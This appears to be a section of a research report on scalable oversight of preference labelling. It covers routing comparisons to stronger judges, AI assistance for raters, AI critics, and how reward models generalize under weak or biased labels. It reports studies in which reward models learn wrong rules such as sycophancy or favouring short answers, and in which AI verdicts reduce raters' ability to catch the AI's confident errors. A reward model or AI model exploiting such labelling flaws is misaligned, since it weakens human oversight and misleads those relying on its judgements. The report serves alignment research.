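The router uses only epistemic uncertainty, because a stronger judge can do little about real differences in people's preferences. This follows the routing rule, which would also leave out the jokes in the invented example. The developer wants to send the second judge the items it will judge better than the first, which aren't always the ones the first judge does worst on.

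On RM-Bench, a test for reward models, the results were:

| Comparisons sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on hard pairs | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 44.9% | 518 seconds |
| 44%, chosen at random | 77.1% | 59.1% | 2,615 seconds |
| 44%, chosen by uncertainty | 81.9% | 65.3% | 3,007 seconds |
| All | 88.1% | 78.9% | 5,642 seconds |

About 9 of the 14 points gained came from using DeepSeek-R1 more often, and the other 5 came from choosing the comparisons well. The uncertain comparisons also took longer to judge, so a developer who assumes every review costs the same will underestimate the total cost.

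When the researchers used the router during RLHF, the benefit was smaller. With about 18% of comparisons sent to the better judge, the trained model won 29.8% of its Arena-Hard comparisons, against 28.5% for random routing and 28.1% for no routing.

The reward model did worse than guessing on the hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. Routing uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to only 65.3%, compared with DeepSeek-R1's own 78.9%. If the reward model had been uncertain about all of its mistakes, routing would have brought accuracy close to 78.9%, so it must have been wrong about many hard pairs without being uncertain.

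### Showing raters the AI's verdict

A developer can give a person an AI's work to read instead of choosing between the person and the AI. Whether this helps depends heavily on what the person sees.

Jain and colleagues compared nine versions of their AI assistant with no assistance, using a separate group of raters for each. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, unaided raters were right 71.3% of the time when the AI's verdict was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw the verdict with a confidence score also did worse when the AI was wrong. Showing the verdict alone caused no statistically significant harm.

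The best version showed only the search results and quotations from web pages. Raters' accuracy rose to 79.3% when the AI was right and didn't fall when it was wrong. When a majority vote of these raters decided the low-confidence sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. But once raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone.

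Shi and colleagues found a similar problem with other kinds of assistance. In one version, people saw the model's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short explanation. In another, the AI split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about:

| | Three suggested answers: unaided / assisted | Smaller questions: unaided / assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's accuracy on all items | 62.5% / 61.7% | 62.5% / 64.5% |
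| Panel's accuracy where the AI was wrong | 36.7% / 20.6% | 36.2% / 21.8% |

With the smaller questions, overall accuracy rose but the panels became much worse at correcting the AI, which is the reason for asking people at all. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this. People rarely picked the correct answer even when it was among the three suggestions and the model's top answer was wrong. In the test of whether a model was lying, they picked it 11% of the time in such cases.

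These comparisons weren't randomised, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed. On two of the eight datasets, the assistants couldn't search the web although the AI working alone could, which probably made their suggestions worse. Still, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they showed people the AI's two most likely answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

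Paying people more may not make them better judges. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked emissions tables that an AI had already labelled. They had a weak tendency to leave errors uncorrected, which saved them work, and bonuses for the best performers didn't improve accuracy. People with less favourable attitudes to AI corrected more of the errors.

A rater who has seen the AI's verdict no longer gives an independent opinion, and neither do raters who consult the same chatbot. Collecting the rater's answer before showing the verdict would record their unaided judgment.

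### AI critics and "flawless" answers

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code by commenting on mistakes instead of giving a verdict. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, so that the errors would be known. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

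The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, they showed a person the answer and the critique and asked for a review. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers that the first had called flawless.

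The difference between 6% and 24% doesn't measure how much the critiques improved people's judgement. The critic selected the answers behind the 24% figure, so those answers may have been worse to begin with. Reviewers might also have accepted some criticisms that were wrong. If the reviewers were right, about three-quarters of the critic's flags didn't reveal a serious problem.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than people did. Longer critiques found more real problems but contained more false alarms. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could edit or delete them, caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms. McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on critic-assisted labels, so their results don't show whether the extra corrections would produce a better model. They warn that critics might remove some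 human biases but introduce new, consistent ones.

Most routers send a case on only when there is some sign of doubt, such as low confidence or a split vote. The critic examined labels that the original rater had no doubts about, so it might catch confident mistakes.

### The confident shared error

Confidence-based routing does badly when raters share a misconception. Take the earlier example of three raters who label 900 ordinary comparisons and 100 misleading ones. Their majority is wrong on 122. Suppose a specialist is right on 90% of both kinds, while an AI judge trained on the raters' labels makes the same kinds of mistakes as they do:

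| Items sent on | Second judge | Items reviewed | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 122 |
| Random items | Specialist | 270 | 116 |
| Split votes | Specialist | 270 | 101 |
| Split votes | AI judge with the raters' misconceptions | 270 | 122 |
| All misleading comparisons | Specialist | 100 | 35 |

Sending the split votes to the specialist works better than sending random items, but it doesn't correct the 74 mistakes on which all three raters agreed. Sending the split votes to the AI judge doesn't help, because it has the same misconception as the raters. The method in the last row does far better with fewer reviews, but the developer has to know which comparisons are misleading. The raters' votes and conflicts between the reward model and the base model can both fail to identify them.

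None of these routing studies directly tested whether an AI judge inherits mistakes that raters share. The reward model that Xu, Lu and colleagues trained on human preferences did worse than guessing when style and content conflicted. It may have learned the raters' taste for style, but it could also have picked up the bias in other ways. DeepSeek-R1 did much better on the same pairs, so AI judges don't all have this weakness to the same degree.

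People are at least less likely than a second AI to repeat the first AI's mistakes. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and AI models, compared with 0.60 between those of Sonnet and Gemini. They warn, however, that if cases are routed by an AI's confidence, its confidently wrong answers may never reach a person.

As with unanimous votes, random reviews can catch some of these mistakes. Suppose the reviews show that raters get 60% of dose questions wrong and the reviewer gets 10% wrong. With the invented costs from the start, sending a dose question to the reviewer is then worth $15 and costs $6, even if the raters were all confident and agreed.

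## How does a model behave on the cases left out of training?

A developer who can't get good labels for questions about doses can leave those questions out of the preference data. But users will still ask them, and the model will still answer, generalizing from the examples it was trained on. To train it to decline instead, the developer would have to put dose questions back into the data with labels that favour declining.

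The reward model will also score any response it receives, even on topics its training didn't cover. If the prompts used to train the language model against it include dose questions, the reward model's guesses about doses become the training signal.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose 900 ordinary comparisons have correct labels, and there are 100 dose questions on which raters choose the worse response 90% of the time. A reward model could learn to give higher scores to correct answers, or to answers that most raters would approve. This is how many labels each rule predicts:

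| Training labels | Rule: correct answers | Rule: answers that raters approve |
|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary labels | 900 of 900 | 900 of 900 |
| The same, plus raters' labels on 100 dose questions | 910 of 1,000 | 990 of 1,000 |
| The same 900, plus an expert's labels on 10 dose questions | 910 of 910 | 900 of 910 |

The raters' dose labels favour the approval rule if they stay in the training data. Without them, the remaining labels fit both rules equally well, even though the rules give opposite verdicts on every dose question. Which rule the reward model learns then depends on its earlier training and on which rule is easier to learn. Adding a few expert labels on dose questions would favour the correct rule.

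Real data may not produce a tie even after the exclusion. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive text, and this bias isn't limited to doses. If it also affected some of the ordinary labels, the reward model can learn from them to score assertive answers higher, including answers about doses.

### From checkable cases to uncheckable ones

Researchers can't directly test how a reward model generalizes to questions that nobody can judge. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces 69 tests built from questions with known answers. In each test, a reward model trains on one dataset and then must pick the better of two responses in another. Some tests train the model on easy questions and test it on hard ones, or train it on one subject and test it on another. Others check whether the model has learned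 a particular wrong rule, such as preferring short responses.

Some questions are simply too hard for a model, so the researchers also report

elicitation = accuracy after training on the first dataset / best accuracy after training on the second

If a reward model gets 63% of the second dataset right, but could reach 90% by training on it, its elicitation is 70%.

One test used Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern. After training on easy puzzles, LLaMA-30B, a language model from 2023, scored 75% on much harder ones, where guessing would score 50%. (The paper reports the 75% as accuracy in one place and elicitation in another.) More surprisingly, a reward model trained on Python programming chose the better answer to 84% of questions about US history.

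The tests for wrong rules went much worse:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | Problems that tempt people into a typical reasoning error | 13% | 100% |
| Programming | Science questions that ask for a wrong answer | 42% | 95% |
| Mathematics | Instructions that offer a reward for disobeying | 46% | 92% |
| Raven's matrices | A test of sycophancy | 94% | 97% |

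An accuracy of 13% is far below chance, so the reward model was consistently applying a rule that gives wrong answers there. The high scores in the last column show that it could learn the right distinctions when it had examples of them.

Clymer and colleagues compared the reward models with a policy that needs no preference training and always picks the response to which the base model assigns a higher probability. Across the tests, the trained LLaMA-30B agreed with this policy 70% of the time and with the correct answer 66% of the time. The researchers suggest that training may bring out features common in internet text, such as an agreeable persona, but call their evidence weak. Larger models, up to 30 billion parameters, did better on the ordinary tests but no better on average on the tests for wrong rules.

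The researchers also tried seven ways of adapting the model on 15 of the hardest tests. The best one still did about as badly as guessing, or worse, on six. They picked these 15 partly because ordinary training failed on them, so developers shouldn't expect the same failure rate in general.

When six of the 650 training examples came from the second dataset, the reward model's behaviour changed completely in most of the tests. The exception was a reward model trained on data in which the better response was also the shorter one. It kept choosing short responses even when the longer response was better in 10% of its training examples.

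### From easy questions to hard ones

Two studies from 2024 gave more encouraging results for questions with a single correct answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave models either easy or hard examples with correct answers and tested them on hard questions. They measured

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

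where each term is accuracy on hard questions after easy examples, hard examples or no examples. If a model gets 50% right with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap.

Llama-2-70B usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on science, mathematics and general knowledge. It recovered less when the training examples were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%.

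Hase and colleagues also asked when training on easy data works better than training on hard data with more labelling errors. They assumed that hard questions are mislabelled twice as often as easy ones. With error rates of 10% for high school questions and 20% for college questions, models did better on college questions when trained on the high school questions than when trained on the college ones. A developer faces a similar choice when labels are unreliable in one region of the data, but the experiment varied only how many labels were wrong and did not test errors caused by a shared misconception.

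Reward models can also generalize in this way. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on competition mathematics problems from the easiest three of five difficulty levels, partly with labels for each step of a solution. They then used the reward models to score solutions at all five levels. When a 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,024 solutions per problem and the reward model's scores helped choose among them, 52.5% of the final answers were correct. A majority vote among 256 solutions, without a reward model, reached at most 46.0%. Part of the gain may come from the larger number of solutions.

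Mathematics is a favourable case for leaving out hard problems, because their solutions contain many steps that resemble steps in easy ones, but knowing the dose of one medicine doesn't help anyone work out the dose of another. Hase and colleagues think easy examples bring out knowledge a model already has. If so, leaving out dose questions is safest when the model learned the correct doses before preference training. Hase and colleagues also couldn't rule out that their models had already seen the test questions.

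The result was less favourable for chess. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained models on easy puzzles with correct answers. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

### Strong models with weak supervisors

The main experiments by Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, kept the unreliable labels instead of leaving them out. A small language model played the part of the fallible human. The researchers trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. Their measure was

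performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where "student" is the accuracy of the strong model after training on the weak labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after training on correct ones. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student recovers half the gap.

When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks such as answering science questions. On the task closest to this report's subject, predicting which ChatGPT responses people preferred, strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

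Adding a confidence term to the loss, which pulls the student towards its own predictions, improved the result on language tasks. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct, but the student predicts that it is correct. With equal weight on both, the training target becomes 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 100% = 65%, which favours the student's prediction. The added term raised the typical recovery to nearly 80% when the gap between the models was large, but it helped less when the gap was small and sometimes made the results worse.

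When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, longer training also often reduced its accuracy. Accuracy rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once, as it began to copy the supervisor's mistakes. A theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), likewise concludes that the strong model should not be trained too much on weak labels.

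### Why predictable errors survive

Whether a student copies its supervisor's mistakes depends on the pattern of the mistakes as well as their number. Burns and colleagues tested this with science questions and simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. The student ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. In another, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the first supervisor's, and the student became substantially more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

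A third version combined the two by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor whose mistakes the student could reproduce. The student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, so it overcame the random errors but kept the predictable ones.

The training loss explains the difference. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong. If the errors are random, a student can't tell from a question whether its label is wrong. The best it can do on new examples is to give the correct answer a probability of 80%, for an average loss of

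−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50

The student's preferred answer is then always correct, even though a fifth of the labels are wrong. If the wrong labels are instead all on dose questions, which make up 20% of the data, the same student still has a loss of 0.50. But a student that gives the wrong answer on dose questions and the correct answer everywhere else can reduce its loss to nearly zero. Training therefore favours the second student, and more data of the same kind strengthens this effect.

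In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's label to every prompt, so the student could simply copy it. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% on the original tasks to 0.2%, and with the confidence term it fell from about 80% to about 5%. In preference data, length or confident wording could give a milder clue of this kind, since both help predict which response raters chose.

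Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes in the main experiments. This is reassuring only if human mistakes are as hard to copy as a small model's. Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes may be easier to copy, because language models train on enormous amounts of human writing and become good at predicting what people will say. For example, a common misconception about a medicine probably appears many times in that writing.

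### Using weak labels only where the model needs them

A developer could also train a strong model on its own answers where it is likely to be right, and use the weak labels elsewhere. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) does this with a classifier called P(IK), short for the probability that "I know" the answer.

The classifier was trained on the strong model's answers to ARC, a set of school science questions with known answers. Each answer was marked right or wrong, and the classifier learned to predict the mark from the question. On new questions where P(IK) is above 0.8, the strong model trains on its own answer. On the others, it trains on the weak label, shifted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. In one example, the model had to say whether "acid snow" forms when nitrogen and sulphur oxides dissolve in rain. P(IK) was 0.134, so the model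 would train on the weak label.

The researchers used Qwen-14B as the strong model and Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, and tested the method on three sets of questions:

| | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (reading) | CosmosQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 83.8% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| Strong model, all weak labels | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Best rival method | 89.6% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Selective method | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
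| Strong model, correct labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

The selective method did best on all three, but it beat the next-best method by at most one point. Most of its gain over the version without the classifier came from choosing labels. Training on the extra ARC questions alone helped much less.

The classifier also has to generalize to datasets it wasn't trained on. After training on ARC, it separated questions that the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.80 on CosmosQA. On school mathematics problems the AUC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, so a developer who relied on it there would be choosing labels almost at random. A classifier trained on such problems reached 0.69.

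When this approach is used on preference labels, the strong model may have learned from its training data the same wrong dose that the raters believe. It may then be confident in that dose and train on its own mistake. The method also uses weak labels for the questions that are hardest for the strong model, where a weaker supervisor is likely to be unreliable too.

### No labels or biased labels?

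Excluding a region makes most sense when raters' mistakes there follow a pattern the model can learn, and when the model already knows enough to judge the region without the raters' labels. Keeping the labels makes more sense when most are right and the mistakes are scattered, since a model can then become more accurate than its labels. It also makes sense when the model can't learn anything useful about the region from the remaining data.

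In one test, Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of weak labels in which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when about 60% of all the labels were correct, but stopped helping once 70% to 80% were. The supervisor's confidence was well calibrated, so a developer relying only on raters' confidence might do worse.

These thresholds come from question answering and chess, so a developer should measure the effect in the region itself. One way is to get expert verdicts on 200 dose comparisons, train one reward model with the raters' dose labels and another without them, and see which agrees with the experts more often. Suppose the results, for doses and for a second region, are:

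| Region | Accuracy without raters' labels | Accuracy with raters' labels | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses of medicines | 65% | 20% | Exclude the labels |
| Spreadsheet formulas | 65% | 85% | Keep the labels |

(These figures are invented.) The reward model trained without dose labels is still wrong on more than a third of dose questions, so both options are poor, though excluding the labels is better. For the formulas, if the two reward models disagree on 60 of the 200 comparisons, the standard error of the 20-point difference is less than four points, so 200 comparisons are enough to choose between the models.

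If the developer trains a language model against the reward model, average accuracy isn't enough. Clymer and colleagues point out that the reward model must also perform well in the worst case. After training, the developer needs to repeat the comparison on the new model's answers.

The developer can also train on some of the expert verdicts, as long as they keep the rest for testing. In experiments by Clymer and colleagues, six good examples were often enough to change a reward model's behaviour, but 65 weren't enough to overcome the preference for short responses. The developer therefore needs to test the region again to know whether a few expert labels have fixed it.
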